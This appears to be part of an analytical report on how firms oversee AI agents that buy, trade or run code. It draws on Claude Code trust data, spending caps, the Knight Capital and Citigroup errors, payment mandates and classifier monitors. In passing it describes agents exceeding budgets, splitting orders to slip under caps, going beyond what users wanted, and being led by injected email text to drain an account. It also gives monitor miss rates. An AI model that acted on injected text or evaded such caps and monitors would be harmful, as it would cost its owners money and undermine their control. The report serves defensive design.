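So far the wholesaler's own managers have made every decision, but software vendors can also extend what an AI system does by adding AI features to programs the firm already uses or by changing those programs' default settings.

Programming offers a clear example. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that new sessions on its individual and Team plans would start in "auto mode" from 14 August 2026. The previous default asked users to approve the agent's actions. In auto mode, a second AI system checks each action and blocks those it considers dangerous. Users received a notice, and nothing changed for teams whose administrators had already set a default. At a company whose administrator had not set one, the default approver changed from a person to software without anyone there deciding to make the change.

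Anthropic changed the default because its tests suggested that the software catches more dangerous actions than people do. If so, the new default makes many customers safer. Anthropic kept the old setting at first for large customers on Enterprise plans, so that their administrators could review the change. Even if a vendor's new default is an improvement, a customer that never examined it does not know whether its own reliance is justified.

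In purchasing, the equivalent would be an update to the software that matches invoices with orders. Suppose the old version flagged every difference, and the new one uses AI to resolve those it classifies as harmless. Accepting the update is sensible because it clears a backlog and the firm already trusts the vendor. But if the purchasing manager approved the software only to flag differences, nobody at the firm has decided to let AI resolve them.

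An update to the underlying model is harder to notice because no feature or setting changes. A rule in an older ordering system works the same way until somebody edits it, but a new model may respond differently to the same supplier's email. It might be better at reading contracts and also quicker to accept a substitute product. Most firms would reasonably want the newer model, which probably performs better on average, but the 300 clean orders came from the old one. Strictly, the count should restart at zero after every update, and a firm whose model changes every few months may never get back to 300. As a compromise, a firm can run the same past orders through each new model and look for different decisions, though this finds only the kinds of problem those orders contain.

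### Why nobody approves the total

In the wholesaler's case, the purchasing manager ran the pilot, the finance director raised the limits, the department head moved the staff, and the IT team accepted the updates. Each of them compared the new arrangement with the previous one and found a small change with a clear benefit, but none looked back to the arrangement before the pilot, when people read every order.

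Research on AI risks to society describes a similar pattern on a much larger scale. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classes gradual loss of control as unintentional, with no single agent responsible and no single defining event. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls loss of control "passive" when widespread over-reliance on AI undermines human control, as opposed to an AI system escaping it. The wholesaler came to leave $78 million of orders unread through five separate decisions about spending limits.

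Kulveit and colleagues add competition to this account. They argue that people could gradually lose influence over the economy, culture and government without any AI system seeking power. The business decisions they say AI may take over include the choice of suppliers. Firms that keep strict human oversight would be at a disadvantage against firms that give it up, and might eventually be unable to compete.

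For the wholesaler, this pressure seems uneven. At $150 each, reviewing the 6,000 smallest orders costs $900,000 a year, or 7.5% of their value, so a competitor that skips those reviews has a real advantage. Reviewing the 400 orders between $40,000 and $80,000 costs $60,000, less than 0.3% of their value, and few firms would fail because of that. Competition is therefore a good explanation for why firms stop reading small orders, but a weak one for large orders. A firm that knowingly drops its checks to keep up with competitors has also made a choice, so any resulting overreliance is not unintended.

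*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes *Gradual Disempowerment* and a similar scenario for assuming uninterrupted progress in AI. The argument about firms does not depend on this assumption, because spending limits can rise and experienced buyers can leave even if the models never improve.

A more serious weakness is that no published study seems to have followed a purchasing department through all these steps. The experiments support some of the steps separately, mostly in other kinds of work, and the rest is reasoning about incentives. A firm can also break the sequence by comparing, once a year, everything its AI systems are allowed to do with what they were allowed to do at the start. Some firms surely do this, but most of the large firms in Gartner's survey had no complete rule on when AI may act alone, which would make such a review harder.

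### Growing trust in Claude Code

The best measurements of how people give AI more permission over time come from programmers. In Anthropic's study of Claude Code, experienced users ran the agent without approvals about twice as often as new users, and also interrupted it more. The share of sessions run this way rose gradually from users with fewer than 50 sessions to those with about 750, which suggests that trust grew slowly and users did not all switch after one event.

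Experienced users may be growing complacent, even though they interrupt the agent more often than new users do. New users who dislike an action can refuse it when the agent asks for approval. Experienced users who have turned approvals off have to interrupt instead, so some of their extra interruptions may replace refusals. Many interruptions also have nothing to do with errors. Across all users, Anthropic found that 32% of interruptions supplied missing technical context or corrections, while 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Experienced users interrupt about 9% of turns, a turn being one stretch of work by the agent. If their reasons are the same as everyone else's, they supply context or corrections in only about 3% of turns. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* points out that even experienced users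 let more than 90% of turns run without interruption.

Users' settings also support this reading. In June 2026, Anthropic found that 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a standing rule allowing some commands without approval, and the share was rising by about five percentage points every five weeks. Many of these rules were much broader than they looked. For example, a rule that allows any Python command lets the agent do almost anything, because a Python program can delete files or send data elsewhere. A purchasing manager could make the same mistake by writing a rule that accepts any amendment from an approved supplier.

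Anthropic prefers the other interpretation, that experienced users supervise better, and data from its own staff provide some evidence for this. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on the staff's hardest tasks doubled, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. Some of the extra trust was therefore probably justified, at least among employees of the company that makes the agent.

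The figures do not show how well users supervised the agent, because Anthropic did not measure what share of its errors they caught. A higher rate of interruptions could mean better supervision, harder tasks or more mistakes by the agent. The comparison also may not show people changing with experience. It covers users who joined after 19 September 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions by publication in February 2026 had averaged about five a day. People who use an agent that heavily may have trusted it more from the start. Claude Code also asked for approval by default at the time, and some users may simply have taken a while to change the setting.

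Both readings are probably true of different people. The data show that individual users' choices can greatly expand an AI's permissions within months, and this part of the argument matters most for firms.

But all of this happened in coding. Anthropic suggests that trust may develop more slowly in fields such as finance, where checking an agent's output can take a lot of effort. That would slow the growth of dependence in purchasing. The difficulty of checking would also make the resulting trust less reliable. Programmers often discover misplaced trust when a program breaks, but a buyer who pays 5% too much still receives the goods on time and may not notice the overpayment.

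## The case for hard limits instead of human attention

Market regulators, auditors, designers of payment systems and some AI researchers want hard limits between an AI agent and the firm's money, meaning controls that block a transaction outright. They think a firm should depend neither on the agent's record, which supporters of delegation trust, nor on close human supervision, which critics worry is lacking. A person can dismiss a warning on a screen, as a trader at Citigroup did in 2022, so a warning is not a hard limit.

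*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) compares agents to drivers. Lessons make drivers better, but cities also build roundabouts and use cameras to enforce speed limits. The paper calls for similar infrastructure for AI agents, meaning technical systems outside the agent that shape what it can do. A budget written into an agent's instructions is more like a driving lesson, and agents sometimes exceed such budgets. A hard limit has to run in separate software that the agent cannot change.

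A limit works even if the firm has measured neither the agent's error rate nor the share of errors that its reviewers catch, and it works the same way on the ten-thousandth order as on the first. Take the wholesaler whose agent places $78 million of unread orders a year, or about $312,000 per working day. Suppose the firm blocks any order that would take the day's total above $500,000. Even if every order is wrong and nobody notices for three days, the agent can commit the firm to at most $1.5 million of purchases. A loss of a tenth of that would be $150,000.

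Chan and colleagues see infrastructure as a complement to better agents. One of their proposals, an "oversight layer", would detect when an agent needs outside intervention and let someone reject its action. But they warn that people may ignore the layer's flags if they come too often, and suggest that a trusted automated system could review actions instead.

### What each control stops

The table shows how the wholesaler could use each of the main controls. The figures are invented.

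| Control | Rule at the wholesaler | What it stops |
|---|---|---|
| Cap per deal | Block any agent order above $80,000 | One order with an extra zero |
| Cap per day | Block orders that take the day's total above $500,000 | A fault that repeats an order |
| Tolerance | Hold any confirmation priced over 2% above the order | A large price rise slipped into a PDF |
| Permitted suppliers | Order from and pay only firms on a list the agent cannot edit | Payments to a fraudster |
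| Separate agents | Give the negotiating agent no access to the bank | A deceived negotiator sending money |
| Delay | Hold payments to a new bank account for two days | A transfer that someone questions in time |
| Signed mandate | Let payment firms refuse purchases outside terms a manager signed | An agent claiming authority it lacks |
| Automatic shut-off | Suspend the agent after 100 orders in an hour | A runaway fault of unknown cause |

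A firm needs both caps. An agent stuck in a loop could place 1,000 orders of $79,000 without exceeding the cap per deal, while a daily cap alone would let it spend $500,000 on one wrong order.

Auditors have long asked firms to separate duties, so that the clerk who chooses a supplier cannot also pay it. Separation matters even more for agents built on language models, because they can mistake text in an email or on a web page for an instruction. Chan and colleagues give the example of an attacker who uses such text to make an agent drain a bank account. If the negotiating agent cannot make payments, the attacker can still trick it into agreeing to a bad contract, but cannot make it transfer money. The protection is weaker if the agent that makes payments reads the same email.

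A delay helps only if somebody uses the time, for example to call the supplier on a known number and confirm its new bank details. Chan and colleagues also propose rollbacks, which are tools for undoing an agent's actions. A bank transfer is hard to undo once the recipient has moved the money, so it is better to hold the payment while cancelling it is still easy.

The same researchers suggest giving agents their own channel into a digital service, so that the operator can shut agents off without locking people out. The wholesaler could then suspend its agent while its buyers kept ordering by hand, provided it still had enough of them.

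The wholesaler can adopt most of these controls alone. Signed mandates are different because suppliers or payment firms have to check them.

### Knight Capital and the market access rule

US law requires stockbrokers to have hard limits. In November 2010 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets, adopted the market access rule, Rule 15c3-5. Under the text in the Code of Federal Regulations (*17 CFR § 240.15c3–5*, 2011), a broker's controls must be reasonably designed to reject orders that would take the broker or a customer over a preset total of credit or capital. They must also reject orders that are too large, badly priced or apparently duplicated, whether judged individually or over a short period. With narrow exceptions, the broker must control these systems itself. It must also review them at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify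 that they comply.

Knight Capital, a broker that handled about a tenth of US share trading, shows what can happen without hard limits. The main account is the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a settlement in which Knight neither admitted nor denied most of the findings.

Knight used an automated router to split customers' orders into smaller ones and send them to the market. In late July 2012, Knight began installing new code on the router's eight servers. The code was meant to replace an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003 but never deleted, and reused the setting that had once switched Power Peg on. A technician forgot to copy the new code to one of the servers. Knight had no written procedure requiring a second person to check the installation, and nobody noticed the mistake.

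On 1 August, about an hour and a half before the market opened, an internal system at Knight began sending staff emails that mentioned an error, "Power Peg disabled". It sent 97 of them before the opening bell. Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally did not read them.

When trading began, orders that reached the eighth server activated Power Peg. The old function had once counted the shares it bought or sold and stopped when an order was filled. In 2005 Knight had moved that counter elsewhere in the program without retesting Power Peg, so the server kept sending orders after the customers' orders were filled. The 212 customer orders it processed led to 4 million trades in about 45 minutes. Senior staff saw a large position building up in one account but could not quickly tell where it came from. While trying to fix the problem, the technology team removed the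 new code from the seven servers that were working properly, which activated Power Peg there too.

Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy, and it had mistakenly sold about $3.15 billion of others. It lost over $460 million.

Knight had limits, but they could not stop the orders. The account where the shares accumulated had a $2 million limit, but Knight had never linked it to any automated control on the firm's overall exposure. A cap on order prices did not apply to these 212 orders because customers had sent them before the market opened. Knight's main risk-monitoring tool relied on a person watching a screen that did not show the limits, and the tool's figures lagged when trading was heavy.

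An automatic block would have been much faster. If the unwanted positions, about $6.65 billion in total, had grown at an even rate, they would have passed the $2 million limit within the first second. That limit may have been too tight to enforce automatically, since the account also held other positions. But even a $100 million limit would have stopped the router after about 41 seconds. At the same ratio of loss to position, Knight would have lost around $7 million.

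Knight's case strongly supports hard limits, but it does not show that they can replace human attention. According to the SEC, a simple double-check of the installation could have averted the event. Human reviews had also failed to find the missing limits. Knight's initial assessment mostly listed its existing controls and confirmed that they worked as intended, without considering what would happen if the router malfunctioned. In March 2012 the chief executive signed a certificate, believing that the firm complied with the rule. Knight's managers therefore had limits and paperwork to reassure them, but the firm was relying on its router far more than they realised. Knight agreed to pay a $12 million penalty in what the SEC (2013) described as its first enforcement action under the rule.

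Knight's router followed fixed rules and was not an AI agent. It also traded on exchanges, where a wrong order can go through in a fraction of a second. A wholesaler can often phone a supplier and cancel an order the same afternoon, so it has less need for a limit that works within seconds. But Knight could sell its unwanted shares, while a firm that orders too many custom parts may be unable to resell them.

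### Signed mandates for AI agents

Knight's limits would have protected only Knight's own systems. Designers of payment protocols want other firms to enforce a buyer's limits too. The most prominent attempt is the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which Google announced in September 2025. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* describes how it works.

Before an agent buys anything, its user signs an "open mandate", a digital document that states what the agent may buy and how much it may pay. When the agent finds something to buy, it signs a "closed mandate" for that purchase. The merchant and the firms that provide and process the payment compare the two mandates and refuse the purchase if it breaks the user's terms. They must compare them using ordinary code that always gives the same answer to the same input. They may not use a language model, because a cleverly worded message might cause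 it to make an exception.

AP2's *Payment Mandate* lists the terms a user can set, including an amount range for each payment, a total budget, permitted payees and a range of dates. Suppose a purchasing manager lets an agent pay three steel suppliers up to $50,000 per payment and $200,000 in total. If the agent has already spent $180,000, the system should refuse another $30,000 payment, even though it is under the $50,000 limit. This requires someone to keep a running total, and at least one vendor, Farigate, so far records these budgets but doesn't enforce them.

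Limits of this kind are also easy to enter wrongly. AP2's payment page defines the maximum amount as a whole number of cents, but the example beneath it gives the maximum as 100.50. If a firm enters a limit in dollars and the software reads it as cents, the limit will be a hundred times too low, and the firm will find out when its payments fail. The opposite mistake makes the limit a hundred times too high, which the firm may not notice because its payments still go through.

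AP2 is at an early stage. Google's *We’re donating Agent Payments Protocol to the FIDO Alliance* announced that the company had given AP2 to the alliance, an industry association for open standards, and released version 0.2, which added payments made while no human is present. A FIDO working group chaired by members from Mastercard and Visa is using AP2 as part of the foundation for a standard. UCP is a wider protocol for automated shopping, and its *AP2 Mandates* defines the mandates as an optional extension that works only if both sides support it. In July 2026, Lumar's *AP2* rated adoption as "early pilots", with a flat trend.

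The protocol also suits shoppers better than wholesalers. Google's example is an agent that buys limited-run tickets the moment they go on sale. A steel contract also has freight terms, delivery dates and penalties, and the buyer may pay the invoice months later. Developers can define new kinds of limit, so AP2 could eventually cover some of these terms. For now, its specification doesn't cover one agent passing its authority to another, which a firm might want if it uses separate agents to negotiate and pay. It also lets one company play every role, leaving no outside firm to check the agent.

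### SourceDay's tolerances

Firms already use tolerances in their dealings with each other. SourceDay sells software that manages purchase orders for manufacturers and distributors, who spend $20 billion a year through it. Their suppliers often ask to change a price, quantity or date after an order has gone out. The company says its software identified 597,000 such changes as eligible for automatic handling and executed 52,000 of them without manual intervention (SourceDay, 2026).

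The customers set the tolerances. The most common recommendations were to accept price decreases, small price increases, and deliveries less than 7 days later or less than 14 days earlier. If a change falls outside the tolerances, or the software is uncertain, the process pauses and a person decides.

The software therefore acted alone on only about 9% of the changes it classified as suitable. SourceDay does not explain what happened to the other 91%. Customers may have restricted the AI, as defenders of hard limits could argue, or some may not have turned the feature on. SourceDay reports that automated orders resolve changes about 30 hours faster, but gives no error rate for the 52,000.

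Small changes can also add up. If a supplier raises its price by 2% four times, and the software compares each new price only with the previous one, every increase is within a 2% tolerance but the buyer ends up paying 8.2% more. Similarly, four delays of six days each make a delivery 24 days late. A firm can prevent this by measuring every change against the original order.

### Errors that nobody foresaw

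Critics of hard limits object that people can write rules only for mistakes they have imagined. For example, in October 2011, one of Knight's trading desks mistakenly used test data to generate real price quotes, and the firm lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that problem but did not consider whether it could stop erroneous orders from other systems. Ten months later, its router failed for a different reason.

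A cap on total spending answers much of this objection, because the firm doesn't need to predict why its agent might overspend. This is why the market access rule requires aggregate limits as well as checks on individual orders. But a total cap stops only errors that are large or fast. If an agent wrongly agrees to pay for freight on every order, its spending may never look unusual.

### Many deals under one cap

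An agent can also get around a cap by splitting a purchase. If the wholesaler's system rejects an order for $300,000, the agent may try four orders of $75,000, perhaps only to fill the warehouse's request. A weekly cap on total spending with each supplier would stop this, provided it counts orders from every agent that can buy from that supplier.

Cumulative caps can also have loopholes. *Amend a mandate*, a documentation page from the payments company Dakota, describes two. Customers who wanted to raise an agent's limit used to cancel the old mandate and create a new one, which reset the agent's recorded spending to zero. An agent that had spent $9,000 of a $10,000 monthly limit could then spend another $20,000 under a new $20,000 limit, for a total of $29,000 in one month. In Dakota's new version, which is still in early testing, past spending carries over, so the agent would have $11,000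 left. The second loophole was that each supplier could have a separate budget, so adding suppliers raised the total. Dakota now requires an overall ceiling, on either the amount or the number of payments, before a customer can add a supplier.

### Limits that loosen

A more serious objection is that firms raise their limits. When a limit blocks a good order, a buyer complains, but nobody complains about a bad order that a looser limit lets through. The manager who sets the limit therefore hears mostly reasons to raise it.

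This happens even where the law requires limits. FINRA, the industry body that oversees American brokers, reported in *Market Access* that examiners found brokers with no policies for changing their thresholds during the day. Such policies would require brokers to get approval, record their reasons and make sure temporary increases ended. FINRA's *Market Access Rule* adds that some brokers relied on vendors' controls without understanding how they worked. The findings do not show how common these failures are, but a wholesaler that no regulator examines probably manages its limits less strictly than a broker.

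Brokers also get little help in choosing thresholds. According to Mondaq, the SEC staff's 2014 guidance leaves the choice to "reasonable business judgment". FindKnowDo's *FINRA Highlights Compliance Focus for 2026* still lists unreasonable thresholds among the problems FINRA found.

The usual reply is to require a second signature for every change to a limit. Dakota does this, and the signer must be someone other than the person the mandate is tied to. This relies on human attention again, but on far less of it. Reviewing all of the wholesaler's 10,000 orders at $150 each would cost $1.5 million a year. The wholesaler raised its agent's limit only four times in two years, so it could spend $5,000 on a careful review of each increase, or $20,000 in total. People are also more likely to concentrate on a decision that comes up twice a year than on one that comes up 40 times a day.

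But the second signer needs to see how far unread orders have grown since the first limit, as well as the latest request. A signer who saw only the wholesaler's last increase would probably approve it, while one who also saw the total growth might ask for evidence that the agent could handle larger orders.

### Bad deals inside the limits

A second signature does not help with a bad deal that breaks no rule. If the wholesaler's agent pays 5% too much on all $78 million of unread orders, the firm loses about $3.7 million a year. None of these orders breaks a rule, because each is below $80,000, goes to a permitted supplier and matches its invoice, and the daily total stays well under $500,000.

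A firm can block some of these deals if it has an independent price to compare them with. For standard steel tube, it could reject any order more than 3% above a published index. A custom part may have no such index, and last year's price is a poor substitute if the firm overpaid then too.

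## Do human approvers catch bad transactions?

A bad deal that breaks no limit goes ahead unless a person reads it and objects. Firms that keep an approver on large orders rely on that person to catch bad deals, but hardly anyone has measured how often approvers succeed. The clearest measurement comes from programming, where people caught 13.6% of the dangerous requests they were shown. Results from studies of finance professionals are more mixed, because some also reject good advice from AI.

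### Why approvers look less closely

An approver who thinks errors are rare has a good reason to check less. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, treats checking as a search. If it takes κ minutes on average to find an error that is there, the chance of finding it within V minutes is

1 − e^(−V/κ)

The first minutes of a check find the most errors, and a sensible reviewer stops when another minute of checking is likely to save less than a minute of later work. In Lijo's example, an error takes on average five minutes to find, ten minutes to fix, and ten hours to sort out if it gets through. If the AI errs on 10% of its drafts, the best length for a check is about 12 minutes, which catches 92% of the errors. But a reviewer who believes the AI errs on only 1% will stop after 50 seconds and catch 15%. This reviewer is fully alert but has underestimated the error rate, as anyone might after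 months of clean approvals.

The model assumes that reviewers care about all the harm an error causes, but approvers often bear little of it themselves. If the approver in this example counts only the one hour she would spend dealing with an error, and not the nine her colleagues would spend, checking is no longer worth her time, even if she knows that the AI errs on 10% of drafts. If she refuses an order, however, the warehouse may complain to her the same day.

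Some people also prefer not to know what is wrong with a decision that earns them money. In an experiment in *Preference for Explainable AI* (Chan, 2026), participants played a lender who could see an AI's predictions of who would default. When their bonuses depended on repayment, they asked for the predictions but avoided the explanations, which could have revealed that the AI penalised women and non-white borrowers. An approver whose bonus depends on fast purchasing has a similar reason not to open the losing bids. However, nothing suggests that Chan's participants were professional lenders.

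Approvers also have little time to check each order. At 12 minutes each, reviewing the wholesaler's 40 orders a day would take one person eight hours. Reading only the agent's summary is quicker, but if the agent has misread the freight terms, its summary will contain the same mistake.

Approval fatigue sets in after many harmless requests and makes these problems worse. Lijo's model does not include it, so even the 15% figure applies only to a reviewer who concentrates for the full 50 seconds.

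### Anthropic's test of 1,053 people

In August 2026, Anthropic published a test of how well people review Claude Code's actions. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. They worked in an environment built for the study and knew they were being evaluated, but not for what. Partway through each session, Anthropic changed the displayed text of one permission request to a clearly dangerous command. Approving it did no harm because only the display had changed.

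The testers refused the dangerous command in 143 of the 1,053 sessions, or 13.6%. The automated classifier that replaces human approval in auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Testers caught about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. Anthropic does not say whether it randomized when the command appeared, so the fall may partly reflect differences between the testers who saw it early and those who saw it late.

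Anthropic sells Claude Code with the automated option and benefits if customers let the agent work longer without interruption. The testers also had little reason to be careful, since the code wasn't theirs and they had nothing to lose from a mistake. A manager who has to explain a $200,000 order to the finance director would probably do better than 13.6%, though how much better is a guess. The fall over the session is more worrying than the average. A review of the $2 million steel order pays only if it catches at least 7.5% of errors, so the average tester would just about be worth the cost, but the tired one would not.

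In normal use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission requests, so they get little practice at refusing. Anthropic thinks the high approval rate suggests that many users approve by reflex. The rate alone is weak evidence of that, because a perfect reviewer would also approve 97% of requests if 97% were harmless.

Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. When users approved actions by hand, 6.3% of the sessions contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% when the classifier decided. This comparison is less reliable than the experiment because an AI model graded the sessions and users in the two groups may have been doing different work.

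### Three approvals for Revlon's lenders

Two expensive mistakes at Citigroup show how approval can fail without any AI involved. In August 2020, its subsidiary Citibank was handling a loan to the cosmetics company Revlon. Citibank meant to send Revlon's lenders about $7.8 million in interest but sent them about $900 million, most of it the bank's own money.

According to the trial court's February 2021 ruling, one person entered the payment, a second checked it, and a senior manager gave final approval. To keep the principal inside the bank, they had to fill in three fields in the loan software. They filled in one, and all three approvers believed that was enough. The software displayed a warning that money would leave the bank, but it gave no amount, and the approvers expected the interest to leave.

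If three approvers each independently catch half of all errors, only one error in eight gets past them. At Citibank, the second and third approvers added almost no protection because they shared the first one's mistaken belief about the software. A firm has the same weakness if its three approvers all read the same AI-written summary.

Some lenders returned the money, but others kept about $500 million, and the trial court ruled in their favour. Mayer Brown's *2nd Circ. Gives Citi Win in $500M Revlon Wire Transfer Fight* (2022) reports that an appeals court overturned that ruling in September 2022, partly because the debt was not yet due and the odd circumstances should have alerted the lenders. That December, more than two years after three people had approved the transfer, Citibank settled with the ten remaining lenders, according to Law360's *In re Citibank August 11, 2020 Wire Transfers*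 (2020).

### A pop-up with 711 warnings

On 2 May 2022, a trader at Citigroup's London brokerage wanted to sell $58 million of shares but typed 58 million into the quantity field instead of the value field, which created a basket of shares worth $444 billion. The fullest account is the *Final Notice* (2024) in which the Financial Conduct Authority, a British regulator, fined the brokerage £27.8 million.

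The trader checked the total, but only in one field. That field depended on an outside data feed that was down, so the software used a price of −1 and displayed −58,000,000, the number the trader expected. Other fields on the same screen showed the true value.

A pop-up then listed 711 warnings, of which only the first 18 were visible, and reading them all would have meant scrolling through about 40 screens. According to the *Final Notice* (2024) in which the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) fined the brokerage a further £33.9 million, 65 of the 711 were blocks that nobody could override, and these stopped more than half of the basket. The trader dismissed the rest with one click. A final box gave the total value of the remaining orders, about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK". The pop-up appeared at 08:56 and the first orders entered the trading algorithm at 08:56:40, so the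 trader spent at most 40 seconds on both boxes.

The people monitoring the trades did no better. One team was on leave, and the desk covering for it did not escalate 284 alerts about oversized orders. Another team used a system that filtered out 226 of 234 alerts about suspended orders. That team reported the problem by email 20 minutes after the trader cancelled the order.

The trader discovered the mistake at 09:07, after opening a separate risk system. It showed a fast-growing $800 million short position, which gains when prices fall, instead of a long position of about $1.1 billion. By the time the trader had cancelled everything, Citigroup had sold $1.4 billion of shares by mistake, and it lost $48 million. A hard limit on the basket's total value, like the one the New York desk had used since 2013, would have prevented this.

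The same person missed the error in 711 warnings but recognised it at once on a screen where different data contradicted a clear expectation. This suggests that catching errors depends more on what an approver compares an order with than on how many warnings the software displays.

Both cases are famous because approval failed. Citigroup's staff presumably stop many mistakes that never reach a court or a regulator, so neither case shows what share of mistakes approvers catch.

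### Loan officers, auditors and analysts

Controlled studies have measured how often professionals catch bad transactions, though mostly for loan decisions. In *Calibrated Coarsening*, Dreyfuss and Hoong (2025) asked 150 loan officers, underwriters and processors to approve or deny simplified versions of real applications, and paid them ten cents per correct decision. Some participants had no AI, some saw an AI's risk score, and others saw only whether the score was above a threshold.

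The specialists were about 2 percentage points more accurate with the raw score than with no AI. The yes-or-no signal, with the threshold at 50%, gave them less information but helped more. It made them 6 points more accurate, and they decided about 7% faster than with the raw score. With the raw score, their accuracy remained roughly 10 points below what perfect use of all the information would have achieved.

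Much of that gap came from using the AI too little. In this experiment, the specialists' own reading of an application added nothing to the AI's prediction, so they would have done best to follow it. Less experienced specialists did worse on their own but gained more from the AI, apparently because they were more willing to accept its advice. A purchasing manager may be in a different position. If she knows that a supplier is about to close a factory and the agent does not, she should sometimes overrule the agent.

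ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026) reports that in a field experiment at a lender by Tian Lu of Arizona State University, loan officers made more accurate and fairer decisions when urged to question the AI's recommendations instead of accepting them automatically. The two experiments' results are consistent if the loan officers knew things about borrowers that the AI did not, whereas the specialists in the other experiment had only the forms.

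Auditors can also be too suspicious of AI. In an experiment that the researchers described for the Illinois CPA Society (2026), auditors received the same conclusion from a specialist who relied either more or less on AI. Auditors who had first reflected on their weakest skills gave the advice less weight when the specialist relied more on AI, and thought the specialist less competent. The effect disappeared among auditors who had reflected on their strengths. An approver who feels threatened by an agent may therefore reject its good orders, a costly mistake but the opposite of overreliance.

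AI can also give professionals more to read than they can use. *Generative AI for Analysts* (Xue, Zhang and Zhu, 2025) studied financial analysts after the data company FactSet launched an AI platform in 2023. Analysts who adopted it used 40% more distinct sources, but their forecast errors rose by 59%, and the problem was worst for those with heavy workloads. This was a natural experiment, in which the researchers did not decide who used the platform. Still, the result suggests that attaching a longer report may not help a busy approver.

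No published study seems to have measured how many of an AI agent's bad orders purchasing staff catch. The most relevant trial, *AI Framing and Review Behavior* (Bedard et al., 2026), has no published results in its registry entry. Bedard et al. planned to have finance and human-resources managers review documents containing planted errors, and expected to analyse about 790 people. Some managers would be told that the drafts came from an AI tool, others that they came from a human employee or an "AI employee".

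### Fewer and larger reviews

One remedy is to ask people for consent less often, about bigger decisions. Users of Claude Code reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval, compared with 3% of its requests for single actions. This suggests that people read the plans, though part of the difference is surely that a plan contains more to disagree with. Users may also reject a plan because they want something else, not because they have found a danger.

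A purchasing manager could approve a quarter's sourcing plan for steel tube, with expected volumes and prices for each supplier, instead of 200 separate orders. She would see if the agent was about to buy ten times last year's volume, which is hard to notice one order at a time. But she would miss an error that the agent makes later, when it turns the plan into orders, so someone or something still has to compare the orders with the plan.

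Merging reviews does not help if it only lets approvers clear more items with one click. Citigroup's pop-up combined 711 warnings into a single decision, and nobody read them. The trader had already decided that the order was correct, and went ahead even after the final box showed one very large number.

### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

The manager could also write down the quantity and price she expects before she opens the agent's recommendation. This would give her independent figures to compare with the agent's, like the one that finally alerted the Citigroup trader. Doing this for the 400 orders a year above the wholesaler's $80,000 limit would take about 33 hours, at five minutes per order.

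In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested three designs that force people to think, including one that made them decide before seeing the AI's suggestion. As a group, the designs reduced overreliance, but participants rated the most effective ones worst. Approvers who can choose their own software settings will probably turn such a feature off.

The details of a prompt also matter. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) compared several prompts in AI-assisted writing, some of it containing errors. People missed the fewest errors with a prompt about the assumptions behind the AI's plan, and the most with a "what if" prompt. The difference was statistically significant but small, and neither prompt differed significantly from no prompt. Adding a box with the question "Have you considered the alternatives?"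 may therefore not help people catch more errors.

An approver's independent judgement also has to be accurate enough to help. A manager who hasn't bought steel for three years may write down a price further from the market price than the agent's, then reject a good deal because of it.

### Planted errors

A firm can measure its approvers the way Anthropic measured its testers, by slipping known errors into the orders they review. Twenty planted errors a year are enough to tell a careful approver from one who approves orders without checking them. An approver who catches half of all errors will find at least five of the 20 about 99% of the time, while one who catches 5% will do so less than 1% of the time.

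The planted errors may also improve the reviews. If the agent errs on 1% of the wholesaler's 400 large orders a year, the manager sees four bad orders, or one in every 100. Adding 20 planted ones raises that to about one in 18, which gives her a reason to keep looking. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists accurate expectations of a system's performance among the possible remedies for automation bias. A manager who learns that she missed three planted errors will also have a more accurate view of her own performance.

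The firm must put a block after the approval step so that no planted order reaches a supplier. The planted errors should resemble the agent's real mistakes. If every one is an extra zero, approvers will learn to look for extra zeros, and the test won't measure whether they would notice a bad freight clause. A manager who suspects a test may also read more closely than usual, although Anthropic's testers knew they were being evaluated and still missed most of the dangerous commands.

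### A second AI as reviewer

A second AI system can check every order without getting tired. The best-documented example is the classifier in Anthropic's test, and *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains its design. The classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's actions. Anthropic removes the agent's commentary so that the agent cannot talk the classifier into a bad decision. A purchasing firm could likewise give its second AI the warehouse's request, the bids and the draft order, but withhold the negotiating agent's summary.

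The classifier did less well on real mistakes than on the commands in the test. In an earlier evaluation, it missed 17% of 52 cases in which Claude had gone beyond what a user wanted, though with so few cases the true rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had consented to. The equivalent in purchasing would be a reviewer that detects an unusually large order but approves it because the warehouse had asked for steel tube, though not that much of it.

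Anthropic also had to choose between missed dangers and false alarms. A quick first check missed only 6.6% of the dangerous actions but blocked 8.5% of the harmless ones. A slower second check of the flagged actions cut false alarms to 0.4% but raised misses to 17%. At these rates, the wholesaler's 10,000 orders a year would produce about 850 false alarms with the quick check alone and 40 with both. For orders of screws, the second check is clearly worthwhile. For the 400 largest orders, the quick check alone would raise only 34 false alarms, which a firm might willingly accept in order to miss fewer bad orders.

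The larger problem is that two AI systems can make the same mistake. If the agent errs on 1% of orders and the reviewer independently misses 11% of those errors, about one order in 900 goes out with an error. But suppose half of the agent's errors come from misreading a certain PDF layout, and the reviewer runs on the same model and misreads it too. The reviewer then catches at most half of the errors. A reviewer from a different vendor should share fewer mistakes, though models trained on similar data may still share some.

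A human approver will not necessarily catch the bad transactions that an automated check misses, because the same cases can be hard for both. In Anthropic's experiment, people caught about 15% of the commands that the classifier caught, but only 5% (6 of 116) of those it missed. Adding human review to the classifier would have raised the share caught from 89.0% to 89.6%.

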